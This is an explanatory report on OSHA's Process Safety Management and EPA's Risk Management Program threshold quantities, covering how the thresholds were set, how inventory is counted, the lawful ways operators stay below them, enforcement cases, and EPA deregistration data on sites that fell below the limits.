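# Chemical safety thresholds, sites that stay below them, and the precedent for AI rules

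## What is a threshold quantity, and what changes when a site crosses one?

Many workplaces in the United States keep tons of chemicals that could poison or burn people if a tank or pipe failed. They include refineries and chemical plants, but also water treatment works, farm suppliers and cold stores that use ammonia as a refrigerant. Two federal rules set out how operators of such sites must prevent a catastrophic release. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the Process Safety Management standard (PSM) in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed its Risk Management Program (RMP) in 1996 to protect the public around the site.

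Each rule lists chemicals and sets a weight for each one, called the threshold quantity. The rule applies when a site holds at least that much of the chemical in one process, meaning a vessel, or a group of connected or nearby vessels, that a single accident could involve. Regulators call a process that holds this much a covered process. Threshold quantities range from 100 pounds for the most toxic gases on OSHA's list to 20,000 pounds for some of the milder toxic substances on EPA's. A site that stays below the threshold in all its processes has none of the duties described below, but it still has a separate general duty to prevent serious harm, whatever quantity it holds.

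### From Bhopal to two rules

In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people living near the plant. OSHA then looked at American producers and users of the same chemical. In *Regulations (Preambles to Final Rules)* (1992), its published reasoning for PSM, OSHA wrote that it had found its existing standards covered routine exposure and, in places, spills, but none set out precautions against a large accidental release. In August 1985 a plant in Institute, West Virginia, released two toxic chemicals and injured 135 people. OSHA began a programme of special inspections, and in July 1990 it proposed a standard for managing hazardous processes. By then an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas had killed 24 people, by OSHA's count.

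The Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 required OSHA to act on the proposal by issuing a process safety standard within a year, and specified the minimum it had to contain. The law also required EPA to list at least 100 substances that could cause death or serious injury in an accidental release, set a threshold for each, and write prevention rules for sites that held more than the threshold. Congress named sixteen of the substances itself, including ammonia, chlorine and methyl isocyanate.

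OSHA published PSM in February 1992, and EPA followed with two rules. The first, *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994), set threshold weights for 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of high explosives. In a press release, EPA (1994) called it the agency's first final rule on preventing chemical accidents. The second rule, issued in June 1996, set out what sites above the thresholds must do. Together the two rules make up the RMP regulations (EPA, *Did the Risk Management Program final rule affect the List Rule?*). Fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate is on neither agency's list.

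### What a covered site has to do

PSM has fourteen elements. The employer first compiles written information on the process, including the hazards of its chemicals, the maximum intended inventory, the safe limits of temperature and pressure, and the design of the relief systems. A team then uses this information to carry out a process hazard analysis, a methodical search for ways the process could fail and what would follow. Four elements cover daily work: written operating procedures, training, contractor management, and permits for welding and other hot work. Three more keep the plant as its designers intended, through maintenance of critical equipment ("mechanical integrity"), a safety review before a new or altered unit starts up, and a procedure for approving changes. Employers must also investigate incidents, plan for emergencies and audit their own compliance. The last two elements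 require employers to involve employees in the programme and to give safety information to the people who need it, even if it is a trade secret.

RMP overlaps heavily with PSM but focuses on harm beyond the site. The operator has to assess how far a release could travel and whom it could reach, run a prevention programme, prepare an emergency response, and file a risk management plan with EPA that describes all of it. The amount of prevention work required depends on which of three levels a process falls into. Program 1, the lightest, is for processes whose worst-case release would not reach any place where the public might be, and which have had no accident with serious off-site effects in the past five years. Program 3, the heaviest, covers processes that are also subject to PSM, along with those in certain industries such as refining and basic chemicals. Program 2 covers everything else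 and requires a simpler hazard review instead of the full process hazard analysis. Most sites that fall under both rules end up in Program 3, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management Plan Regulatory Requirements*, and for them many of the two rules' prevention requirements are identical.

PSM applies at or above the threshold, while RMP applies only above it. In a letter about ammonia, OSHA (1994) gave the PSM threshold as "10,000 pounds or more". OSHA therefore requires a safety programme from a cold store with exactly 10,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system, but EPA does not require a plan until the store has more than that. The gap is much wider for chemicals to which the agencies assigned different threshold weights. EPA gives the example of a site with enough chlorine for PSM but too little for RMP, and confirms that RMP does not apply to it.

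Such a site is also hard to find in federal records. When OSHA wrote PSM, it asked whether employers with a threshold quantity should have to notify the local OSHA office. Some commenters wanted this, while others thought it would be a burden or duplicate what EPA would collect. OSHA decided against it because other laws already required similar reports and it would get plant locations from EPA, so it has no register of the sites that PSM covers. EPA has one for RMP because every covered site files a plan. A review draft of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023) for a later revision of the rule counted 11,740 facilities with current plans. A waterworks with 2,000 pounds of chlorine would be under PSM, but it would have no plan on file with EPA and no notice on file with OSHA. It may still appear in the chemical inventories that sites send to state and local planners under the Emergency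 Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986.

### Where the numbers came from

These are some of the thresholds as they stand, in pounds.

| Chemical | PSM threshold | RMP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia (anhydrous) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Acrolein | 150 | 5,000 |
| Acetaldehyde | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Flammables | 10,000 (flammable liquids and gases as a class, with exceptions) | 10,000 (each listed substance) |

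Acrolein, a highly toxic liquid, comes under PSM at about a thirtieth of the weight that brings it under RMP. Methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, comes under PSM at 250 pounds and under RMP at 10,000, a fortyfold difference. Both agencies were responding to the same disaster under the same statute, but they used different methods to set their thresholds, which explains most of the gap.

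OSHA took every chemical in its appendix of toxic and reactive chemicals from at least one list that others had already published. The sources included New Jersey, Delaware, the World Bank, the European Communities' Seveso Directive on major accident hazards, British guidance and an American industry group. OSHA consulted the same sources for the threshold quantities, but in its 1992 preamble it described calculating them with a method modelled on Delaware's.

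For toxic chemicals the calculation used a Gaussian dispersion model, a standard way of estimating how a plume thins out as the wind carries it. OSHA assumed a steady release at ground level lasting one hour, a wind of 4.3 metres per second, average atmospheric stability, urban surroundings, and a gas neither heavier nor lighter than air. In the textbook form of such a model, the concentration directly downwind is

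C = Q / (π · u · σy · σz)

where Q is the mass released per second, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz describe how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards by the time it reaches a given distance. Fix a distance and the concentration that should not occur there, solve for Q, multiply by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, and the result is a weight. OSHA then rounded, generally upwards, to keep the standard simple. It set no threshold lower than 100 pounds, noting that other standards dealt with smaller amounts of toxic material at work.

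How well this fits a real accident varies by chemical. Chlorine gas, for instance, is about two and a half times as heavy as air and tends to stay near the ground, so the assumption of neutral buoyancy suits it badly. The result is a consistent ranking of chemicals by concern, but at best a rough guide to what would happen on a given street.

For chemicals that can detonate or decompose explosively, OSHA based the threshold quantity on the amount needed to produce a blast overpressure (pressure above that of the surrounding air) of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres.

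In its proposal of January 1993 and the final rule a year later, EPA instead chose toxic substances mainly by how little of them kills laboratory animals and how readily they evaporate. One toxicity test was whether a concentration of half a milligram per litre of air, or less, killed half the animals breathing it. The agency then ranked the chosen substances by a score that combined toxicity with volatility, and gave substances with similar scores the same threshold. The final rule has seven threshold levels: 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pounds. The ranking did not determine the ends of this scale. EPA chose 500 pounds to represent a drum-sized container and 20,000 pounds to represent what it called typical handling quantities. EPA had also asked for comment on a method closer to OSHA's, which would have worked back from a dangerous concentration at 100 metres, but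 commenters showed little support for it.

The order of the chemicals on EPA's scale reflects their hazard, but the absolute weights depend a good deal on the sizes in which industry stores the chemicals.

Like OSHA, EPA based its threshold for explosives on the effects of a blast 100 metres away. It chose 5,000 pounds because detonating that amount could produce a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch at that distance, with potentially lethal effects beyond the site's fence. More than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users of explosives, objected that other agencies already regulated them. Some pointed out that the existing distance tables for storing explosives used a lower pressure than EPA's and therefore protected the public better. EPA kept the threshold in 1994, but its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention; Amendments* (1998) removed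 high explosives from the list.

The agencies agreed only on flammables, for which both use a threshold of 10,000 pounds, or five tons, because a cloud of vapour could form and explode. OSHA's figure comes from a recommended practice of the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, which applied to sites where more than five tons of vapour could escape within minutes. According to the institute's guidance, clouds from releases as small as one ton had exploded, although most explosions followed releases of more than five. The institute also wanted OSHA to count only the part of a liquid that would vaporize, since most of a crude oil spill stays liquid. OSHA refused because a substance might then be covered under some assumptions about temperature and pressure but not others. It preferred to treat the whole five tons as if it could turn to vapour.

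EPA's thresholds for toxic chemicals are often higher than OSHA's, but in 1993 EPA proposed lower ones for 15 substances. Industry commenters objected that workers stand next to the tank and neighbours do not, so it takes a bigger release to hurt the neighbours. EPA declined to adopt OSHA's figures. The Clean Air Act required it to weigh specified factors and explain its method, while OSHA's thresholds had been set under no such obligation, and EPA needed a procedure it could apply again whenever it added a chemical. But it did revise its own categories, doubling the top of the scale from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds. After that change, only methyl chloride still had a lower threshold under EPA's RMP rule than under OSHA's PSM standard, because EPA also counts it as flammable. Categories also affect the threshold for acetaldehyde, which is 10,000 pounds under EPA's flat figure for flammable substances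 but 2,500 on OSHA's list of toxic and reactive chemicals.

The threshold quantities changed considerably while the agencies were writing the rules. OSHA raised its proposed threshold for anhydrous ammonia from 5,000 pounds to 10,000. It lowered the one for 3-bromopropyne from 7,500 pounds to 100 after deciding to treat the chemical as a poison instead of a reactive substance. An industry consulting group, Organization Resources Counselors, applied its own formula to the list and got 450 pounds for arsine, where OSHA had 100, and 200 for acrylyl chloride, where OSHA had 250. OSHA called the approach interesting, maintained that its own was also correct, and kept its figures.

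Jim Dykes, a safety director at the American Institute of Baking, wrote to OSHA in 1993 that 10,000 pounds of ammonia looked like a "purely arbitrary amount". In its June 1994 reply, OSHA cited ammonia's toxicity and its long history of fatal releases. Those are good reasons to list ammonia, but they do not explain why the threshold should be 10,000 pounds rather than 8,000 or 12,000. On that point, OSHA said only that the increase from 5,000 pounds was meant to reflect the hazard better. It probably could not have said much more, because any threshold within a fairly wide range would have been defensible. For a rule that has to work across thousands of sites, having a definite number may matter more than choosing it precisely.

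EPA acknowledged in 1994 that the thresholds "may not always represent a level below which no hazard exists".

### Why the last hundred pounds matter

In the dispersion model that OSHA used for toxic chemicals, concentration is proportional to the amount released. If a cold store has 10,000 pounds of ammonia in one refrigeration system and the operator removes 100 pounds, a complete release over an hour would therefore produce a cloud one per cent thinner at every point downwind. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure is even less sensitive, because it grows roughly with the cube root of the mass. Taking one per cent off EPA's old 5,000-pound threshold for explosives would have moved the distance for a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch from 100 metres to about 99.7. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the thresholds themselves, since OSHA's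 successive figures for ammonia differed by a factor of two.

A site holding 9,900 pounds is subject to neither PSM nor RMP. At 10,000 pounds it must comply with all fourteen elements of PSM, and just above that it must also file a plan with EPA under RMP. Because PSM already covers the process, the process will usually go straight into Program 3, so the lighter levels of RMP do little to make the change more gradual.

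The cost of crossing a threshold depends on how many processes a site runs and how much of the required work it was already doing. OSHA's final impact analysis in 1992 put the gross cost of PSM for all of industry at $863.5 million a year for the first five years and $390.1 million a year for the next five. Its preliminary estimate had been $638 million a year, which many commenters thought too low. Small businesses would bear about $88.9 million of the annual cost in the first five years. If firms could pass none of the cost on to customers, OSHA expected it to take an average of 1.1 per cent of profits at large establishments and 3.2 per cent at small ones, with a range across industry groups from 0.09 to 15.7 per cent.

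OSHA also expected savings to offset much of this cost. After subtracting gains in productivity and the damage, deaths and injuries avoided, it estimated a net cost of about $143.5 million a year at first, and it expected most industry groups to save more than they spent from the sixth year. An operator who agreed would have less reason to avoid the rule. But some of the benefits go to workers rather than the firm, and savings from accidents that never happen are easy to doubt. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules, did doubt them, and questioned both how well the standard would work and how it would affect small employers.

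Recent official figures for RMP cover the cost of additions to the programme, not the cost of entering it. EPA's 2023 draft analysis estimated that the amendments it adopted the following year would cost $256.9 million a year. About $214 million of that is for studying and installing safer technology, which the amendments required only of certain refineries and chemical manufacturers. The rest, spread evenly over 11,740 facilities, comes to about $3,600 each. Most of the new duties were due to begin in May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, but National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes a proposal that would rescind or modify most of them. For a site near the threshold, most of the cost of crossing it therefore probably still comes from the basic programme, which consists of hazard analysis, written procedures, training, maintenance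 records, audits and the staff time to keep them current.

In 1990, OMB suggested making the duties rise with the hazard. Firms would do a hazard analysis first, and the results would determine which of the other requirements they had to meet. OSHA answered that it could not do this because Congress had prescribed the minimum contents of the standard. Industry witnesses also thought the elements were too interwoven to apply separately. EPA rejected requests to adjust thresholds for population density, safety devices or operating experience because it saw no workable way to do so uniformly across the country. A tank beside a school therefore has the same threshold as one in the desert, although their worst-case assessments under RMP will differ once the tanks exceed it. The American Paper Institute, a trade association, conceded during the PSM rulemaking that a list with cutoffs would catch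 some processes it should not and miss others it should, but said it had been unable to devise anything better.

Most operators never have to decide whether to stay below a threshold. A refinery with a million pounds of flammable liquid cannot get under 10,000, and a dairy that needs 3,000 pounds of ammonia has no reason to think about the limit. Operators whose needs fall close to the threshold do have to decide whether the last few hundred pounds of stock are worth an entire safety programme. If enough of them decide against it, sites should cluster just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

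OSHA expected some businesses to stay below the threshold and did not object. It wrote in the 1992 preamble that a small business might reduce its hazard by ordering smaller shipments more often, so that its stock never exceeded the threshold. The agency had already lowered its estimate of what PSM would cost small firms, partly because it assumed some of them would do this.

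## How is inventory counted, and what lawful routes lead below the limit?

To stay below a threshold, an operator needs to know which pounds count towards it. The text of PSM has only a few lines on this, and most of the detail comes from OSHA's letters answering employers' questions. OSHA gathered those answers into a directive for its inspectors, CPL 02-01-065, which took effect in January 2024. *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals standard* (Keith, 2024) adopted the directive for Alaska's state inspectors and reproduced its text. The directive creates no new duties, but operators can learn from it how OSHA inspectors will count their inventory.

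### How OSHA counts

OSHA counts the amount of a chemical in a process at any one time, not the total that passes through over a week or a year, and it does not consider how likely a release is. A plant could use a million pounds of ammonia a year without coming under PSM if it never had 10,000 pounds in the process at once. But if it reaches 10,000 pounds for even one afternoon, it needs all fourteen PSM elements in place during that time.

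In the directive, OSHA applies this to a warehouse of hairspray and shaving cream, with butane or propane as the propellant. No can holds more than 33 ounces of product, but the cans sit close enough together for one fire to release the contents of many, so the operator has to add up the propellant in all of them. The stock rises and falls with orders, and PSM applies only while the propellant totals 10,000 pounds or more. The operator can't sensibly analyse hazards and train staff for the busy weeks only, so in practice the highest stock of the year determines whether the warehouse must comply.

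The operator also has to work out which vessels belong to the process. Vessels that share piping normally count together, and a hose that workers attach only occasionally is enough to join them. Shutting a valve between two tanks does not separate them, even with a second closed valve and an open vent in between. OSHA disregards these valves and vents because fires and explosions happen in spite of them.

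Unconnected vessels count together only if the same release could involve both, which depends on the chemical. Suppose two pressurized tanks, each holding 8,000 pounds of propane, stand side by side in spill basins that share a wall. A leak from one tank would probably form a cloud, and if it ignited, the fire or explosion could break open the other tank. OSHA therefore counts 16,000 pounds, and PSM applies. If the tanks hold ammonia instead, OSHA treats each as a separate process of 8,000 pounds, which is below the threshold, because it sees no reasonable way for a leak from one to cause a leak from the other.

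Mixtures need one more calculation, which OSHA calls the one percent test. For a toxic or reactive chemical that OSHA lists without a concentration, the operator counts its weight wherever it makes up at least one per cent of a mixture, and leaves out the solvent. Take 2,000 pounds of a mixture that is half chloropicrin, a toxic liquid with a threshold of 500 pounds:

2,000 × 0.50 = 1,000 pounds of chloropicrin

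That is twice the threshold, so PSM applies. The same weight of a 20 per cent mixture would contain 400 pounds, which is below the threshold.

OSHA also lets the operator leave out any part of the process where the chemical barely evaporates, meaning that its partial pressure (its vapour's share of the total pressure) is below 10 millimetres of mercury. OSHA's example is 11,000 pounds of a 3 per cent solution of a chemical with a 100-pound threshold. The solution contains 330 pounds of the chemical, more than three times the threshold. But the chemical makes up less than 0.9 per cent of the vapour above the liquid, so its partial pressure is below about 7 millimetres (0.9 per cent of normal atmospheric pressure, which is 760 millimetres). None of the 330 pounds counts towards the threshold, as long as the operator has documented the calculation.

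A flammable mixture counts in full if the mixture as a whole meets OSHA's definition of a flammable liquid or gas. A tank of such a mixture, with 8,000 pounds of flammable liquid and 2,000 pounds of fine solid that cannot burn, therefore counts as 10,000 pounds, exactly enough for PSM to apply.

Finally, the operator calculates a separate total for each listed toxic or reactive chemical, one for all flammable liquids in the process, and one for all flammable gases. A process with 9,000 pounds of flammable liquid and 9,000 pounds of flammable gas is below the threshold on both counts, although it contains 18,000 pounds of material that could burn in the same fire. RMP would not apply either, because EPA totals each listed flammable substance separately. European rules, by contrast, add different substances together.

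For chlorine, cylinder size can determine which rules apply. A one-ton cylinder holds 2,000 pounds, enough to trigger PSM but not RMP. A second full cylinder in the same process would raise the total to 4,000 pounds and trigger RMP as well. If the owner bought 150-pound cylinders instead, nine stored together would hold 1,350 pounds and trigger neither rule, while a tenth would bring the total to exactly 1,500 pounds and trigger PSM.

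Many chlorine users are waterworks, which can fall outside PSM in two ways. PSM exempts remote sites where nobody normally works. The directive's example is a treatment plant that uses one-ton cylinders, is four miles from the main facility and is visited for an average of an hour and a half of work a day. Federal OSHA also has no authority over state and local government employees, though states with their own OSHA-approved programmes may set requirements for them, and private contractors at a public plant are still covered by PSM. A city waterworks with one full cylinder can therefore be outside both rules without having reduced its inventory.

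### Keeping less on site, or keeping it weaker

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to leave a tank partly empty. In 1994 the president of a Colorado firm asked OSHA about a company whose ammonia tank could hold 20,000 pounds. The company kept only 5,000 pounds in stock, and its distribution system could hold another 2,000. Miles (1994), replying as OSHA's director of compliance programs, wrote that coverage depends on the amount actually in the process, not the equipment's capacity. Even with the distribution system full, this company would have 7,000 pounds, so PSM would not apply.

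He said the company needed effective controls to keep the ammonia below the threshold and had to be ready to show OSHA that it had stayed there. OSHA let the employer choose the form of proof but expected records of past operations as well as current ones. Such proof matters more for a large tank than a small one. The tank in Kuiper's question has room for 15,000 more pounds, so one careless delivery could take it over the limit. A tank with a capacity of 8,000 pounds and nothing else connected to it would need much less proof.

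Advice on RMP is similar. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, suggests redesigning the process to use less of the substance, fitting a smaller tank, or moving a tank out of reach of a release from another process. If those cost too much, the operator may be able to get a limit written into the site's air pollution permit, although some states will not agree to this. Because a permit that only names a maximum weight is hard to enforce, the publication recommends pairing it with records such as delivery receipts, daily or weekly usage, or a log of the tank level.

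In 1992, OSHA suggested that small businesses order smaller amounts more often. This works because only the peak inventory counts toward the limit. Suppose a plant uses 2,000 pounds of ammonia a week and keeps 2,000 in reserve. With a delivery every four weeks, its stock peaks at 10,000 pounds, enough for PSM to apply. With a delivery every two weeks, it peaks at 6,000, though the plant uses the same amount over the year.

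The delivery vehicle may itself carry more than a threshold quantity. While a tanker truck unloads with its tractor attached and the driver present, the Department of Transportation has jurisdiction, and OSHA does not count the truck's contents. But OSHA treats a rail car as storage once the railway has left it on the customer's private track and taken the locomotive away. If the car holds a threshold quantity, it becomes a covered process, and so does any equipment the customer connects to it, however small. The customer must include the car in its maintenance programme even if somebody else owns it. OSHA treats a trailer the same way if the haulier unhitches it and leaves it behind. A site can therefore use small deliveries to stay below the limit if they come by truck, but this often won't work if it draws its chemical from a parked rail car.

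Another option is to buy the chemical in a weaker solution. OSHA lists several substances only in their water-free form, so it does not count hydrochloric acid in water, including the 32 per cent solution sold as muriatic acid. Ammonia in water counts only above 44 per cent. OSHA counts the entire weight of a formaldehyde solution stronger than 37 per cent, water included, towards a threshold of 1,000 pounds, but it counts nothing for a weaker one. In another case in the directive, a truck driver delivers hydrogen peroxide at 60 per cent and dilutes it on its way into the customer's tank. It enters the tank below 52 per cent, the concentration at which OSHA's listing begins, so the tank does not come under PSM.

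Dilution often reduces the danger too, since a weaker solution usually gives off less toxic vapour. But an operator has to check the solution against each rule and each hazard. Dimethylamine in water is outside OSHA's toxic listing but may still be a flammable liquid, in which case the whole solution counts towards the 10,000-pound limit. Hydrofluoric acid (hydrogen fluoride in water) is outside PSM at any strength, but EPA counts it under RMP at concentrations above 50 per cent.

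### Spreading the stock around the site

An operator who cannot manage with less may be able to keep the same amount in several places. OSHA recommends this in Appendix C, an advisory appendix to PSM. OSHA's *Ammonia Refrigeration*, an online guide for cold stores and similar businesses, cites the appendix for the idea that smaller firms with limited resources might reduce their inventory or disperse it to several locations. SAFTENG's *Is "dispersal of inventory" an accepted method to maintain inventories BELOW PSM/RMP*, written for safety practitioners, says it is and traces the point to OSHA's 1994 compliance directive. OSHA kept this position when it replaced the directive. PSM does not apply if each lot is below the threshold and the lots are neither connected nor close enough for a release from one to involve another.

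OSHA explained the reasoning in November 1990, while it was still writing the standard. Its example was a plant that had more than 1,000 pounds of a chemical with a 1,000-pound threshold but used it in small quantities in different areas. OSHA wanted to prevent a release of the whole amount at once, which would be unlikely at such a plant. Dispersing a chemical is therefore easier to justify on safety grounds than removing a few pounds from a single tank, provided the separate lots are independent.

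Whether two groups of containers are independent can be hard to settle. One employer asked OSHA about a warehouse that stored cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, a gas it used to treat plastic bottles. Two racks, at least 120 feet apart, held twelve cylinders each, with 80 pounds of the gas in every cylinder. Each rack therefore held 960 pounds, below the 1,000-pound threshold. OSHA counted them as one process of 1,920 pounds because the racks stood in one open building, and a fire that engulfed it would burst every cylinder despite the distance between the racks and the strength of the cylinders.

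The employer then asked about putting each rack behind a concrete block wall at least eight feet high. OSHA replied that a wall with a suitable fire rating might work if it separated the racks completely, for example by reaching the ceiling. Each rack would then hold 960 pounds, which is 40 pounds, or half a cylinder, below the 1,000-pound threshold. The area where workers treated the bottles would also need separating, because it held at least 160 pounds, enough to bring the total with a single rack to 1,120.

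OSHA accepts walls, distance and drainage basins as ways to separate unconnected vessels, because they work without a person or device having to act. It does not accept sprinklers or self-closing fire doors. OSHA has no standard method for calculating a safe distance, so the employer has to judge it from the chemical, the quantities and the site's layout, and an inspector may later disagree.

In 2006 it seemed that an operator might be able to count parts of a stock separately even if pipes connected them. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, ruled on a Motiva refinery where pipes ran from propane storage tanks to a distribution terminal. PSM covers flammables only if the threshold quantity is "on site in one location", and OSHA had never defined that phrase. OSHRC found that the judge had not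 determined whether the tanks and pipes met that condition. It cancelled the citations and left OSHA to explain what the phrase meant.

According to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2006), the commission also wanted evidence that a release at the tanks could involve the terminal, or the reverse. The note pointed out that an employer might therefore avoid PSM coverage for a unit with less than 10,000 pounds of flammables, even if pipes linked it to a larger stock. On that reading, a company with 30,000 pounds might have divided it among four linked units of 7,500 pounds each and left OSHA to prove that an accident in one could spread to the next.

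OSHA (2007) answered with a formal interpretation in the Federal Register, confirming that nobody has to total a chemical across a whole facility. But within the employer's site, connected vessels count as one process, and OSHA does not have to show that a release could pass between them. It has to show this only for separate vessels near each other. The phrase "on site in one location" still excludes some material, such as the contents of a pipeline or truck outside the property, when the site would reach the threshold only by counting it. OSHA argued that industry had always understood the standard this way, citing American Petroleum Institute guidance that treated physically connected equipment as one facility.

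Under the interpretation, a site can still stay below the limit by dispersing its inventory, but the lots have to be physically separate. In one of the directive's examples, a large process sends a metered flow of flammable liquid through narrow pipes to a smaller unit. Fire walls and distance separate the two, and an accident in one would not be expected to affect the other, but they still count as one process because the pipes connect them. Putting a sister company in charge of half the tanks does not reduce the counted inventory either, because OSHA counts connected equipment on adjoining land together when affiliated employers control it. The interpretation may change, since the commission had said it would review any interpretation in a future case.

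### Tanks that do not count

PSM also exempts flammable liquids that an operator stores or transfers in atmospheric tanks (tanks at or near normal air pressure) and that stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. The operator can therefore keep a large stock of such a liquid without reducing, diluting or rearranging it.

OSHA originally held that the exemption ended when a pipe connected the tank to a process. It applied this view to Meer Corporation, which used alcohol to make botanical ingredients for food and medicines in North Bergen, New Jersey. In January 1995 OSHA cited the company for many PSM violations and one machine-guarding violation, with proposed penalties totaling $30,500. Meer agreed that it stored more than 10,000 pounds of methanol and ethanol but maintained that none of it counted toward the limit. Questions at the hearing referred to 6,500 gallons of methanol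 and 3,600 gallons of a second flammable liquid, identified by a code for denatured alcohol. Together they would weigh more than 60,000 pounds.

OSHA's evidence was weak, as OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Meer Corporation* records. One inspector testified that fixed pipes carried the alcohol into the extraction process, but he had not measured the equipment or the quantities in it. His colleague said workers attached a rubber hose when they needed to fill a vessel, which she had apparently learned from an employee she could not name. The plant's diagrams showed pipes between storage tanks but none leading to the process. The administrative law judge, Richard DeBenedetto, concluded that OSHA had not shown a connection.

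A finding of that kind need not have changed the rule for anyone else. But Meer had also argued that the exemption was too vague to enforce when read with the definition of a process, and OSHA decided that the wording was a problem. Miles (1997), in *Coverage of Stored Flammables Under the Process Safety Management Standard*, told regional offices that OSHA would not appeal, because the text of the standard supported the judge's decision. The agency would stop counting liquid in exempt atmospheric tanks, even tanks connected to a process. It could still use the general duty clause where it could document a serious hazard to workers, but it had to involve its lawyers early because employers were likely to contest such citations. Miles also asked OSHA's standards staff to consider an amendment that would bring connected tanks back in.

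OSHA has since asked employers for information on including atmospheric tanks under PSM. According to the consultancy Primatech, the agency believed this would make workers safer, and asked whether companies already treated the tanks as if PSM applied. The exemption remains in the 2024 directive. A company can store far more than 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid in atmospheric tanks or 55-gallon drums without any of it counting toward the threshold.

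A tank can lose the exemption because of how the company uses it. If the company fits an agitator and blends a product inside, OSHA treats the tank as process equipment and counts everything in it. Some operators fill the space above a flammable liquid with nitrogen to prevent an explosive mixture of vapour and air. If this raises the pressure to more than half a pound per square inch above normal air pressure, the tank is no longer atmospheric under OSHA's definition. When one employer asked about nitrogen at 8 to 10 pounds per square inch, OSHA replied that the exemption did not apply. A measure that reduces the risk of explosion can therefore bring the tank under PSM, although using nitrogen at a lower pressure would avoid this.

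EPA has no such exemption in RMP. But it lists far fewer flammable liquids than OSHA covers, so many tanks that are exempt from PSM are also outside RMP.

### Sites that only appear to be below the limit

An operator who miscounts may wrongly believe that a site is below the threshold. EPA's *Risks of Improper Storage of Hazardous Chemicals at Chemical Warehouses* (2021), an enforcement alert, describes several ways this happens. Some warehouses had not counted every container that the same fire could reach. Others had inventory systems that did not warn them when stock passed a threshold. Operators had also counted only the listed chemicals in mixtures that fall in the most flammable category of the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body. For these mixtures, RMP requires operators to count the weight of the whole mixture.

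It is also risky to assume that a chemical divided among different parts of one warehouse will be counted separately. EPA presumes in its guidance that a warehouse is usually a single process. To treat containers as separate, the operator has to keep them far enough apart that a release from one would not cause a release from another, and no outside event could release the chemical from several at once. EPA and OSHA define a process in the same words, but an operator who relied on OSHA's answer about the two ammonia tanks would be wise to check whether an outside event could damage both.

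Operators can overcount or undercount a chemical held in solution. RMP's threshold for hydrofluoric acid is 1,000 pounds, counting only the hydrogen fluoride in the solution. EPA calculates that a warehouse with a 70 per cent solution would reach the threshold at about 1,429 pounds of liquid (1,000 ÷ 0.70). An operator who counted the water would comply earlier than necessary, and one who assumed that RMP ignores solutions, as PSM does for this acid, could break the law without realizing it.

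Some of the cases in the alert involved amounts far above the threshold. Mann Chemical in Rhode Island had 92 drums of 70 per cent hydrofluoric acid and no risk management programme. Sixteen pounds of liquid in each drum would have passed the threshold. The company pleaded guilty and paid a $200,000 fine. Roberts Chemical, also without a programme, stored 27,467 pounds of ethyl ether, more than two and a half times the threshold for a flammable substance. It pleaded guilty to knowingly violating the Clean Air Act and was fined the same amount. Inspectors found that N&D Transportation, another Rhode Island warehouse, had filed no plan for formaldehyde or peracetic acid. Local fire and emergency authorities seem to have been largely unaware of many of the chemicals there until EPA's inspection in 2018. N&D paid a penalty of $314,658.

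EPA chose these cases to warn other companies, so they are better evidence of how violations happen than of how common violations are. They also complicate counting lawful avoiders from public records, because a warehouse that ignores the rule is missing from EPA's register, just like one whose logbook shows that its stock stayed below the limit.

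## How many operators hold inventories just below the limit?

No published count seems to exist. The most direct statement is in *Managing Risks Under Legal Thresholds* (Desrosiers, 2018), a poster abstract from the Global Congress on Process Safety. Desrosiers wrote that it is common for sites to use controls that keep their chemicals below the PSM and RMP thresholds, and that companies often stretch the limits "by fractions of a percent" or rely on OSHA's exemption for atmospheric tanks.

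Half a per cent of the threshold is 50 pounds for ammonia and, under PSM, 7.5 pounds for chlorine. Margins that small may be less than the error in a tank's level gauge, so some of these companies could be over the limit without knowing it.

Desrosiers's abstract is decent evidence that very thin margins occur, but weak evidence of how common they are, because it reports one consultant's observation. He gave no number of sites and did not name the chemicals or industries. Compliance consultants mostly meet companies with compliance questions, so the practice may look more common to them than it is.

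### Sites that told EPA they had dropped below

EPA's records come closer to a count of these operators. When a site's only covered process falls below the threshold, the operator has six months to notify the agency that RMP no longer applies, according to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*. This notice is called deregistration.

EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* is a single page with four boxes for the operator's reason: the site has reduced its inventory of all regulated substances below the thresholds, it no longer uses any of them, it has shut down, or something else. The form has no space for the amount still on site, so it would look the same for a cold store that had cut its ammonia to 9,950 pounds as for one that had cut it to 900.

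On 24 May 2004, EPA began asking sites why they were deregistering. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), a team from the Wharton School, EPA and other institutions, analysed the first nineteen months of answers in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, a study of the programme's first decade. Of the 15,145 sites that filed plans in 1999 and 2000, 2,978 had deregistered by the end of 2005. More than half of those left before EPA began asking why, so 1,387 have a recorded reason.

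| Reason for deregistering | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer uses any regulated substance | 530 | 38% |
| Shut down | 383 | 28% |
| Reduced inventory below the thresholds | 273 | 20% |
| Other | 201 | 14% |

So 273 sites told EPA that they had gone below the limit but still held some of the chemical. If the same share of the sites that left earlier did too, the total for the period would be about 590, or roughly 4 per cent of the original filers. This is a guess, because the earlier sites may have had different reasons for leaving.

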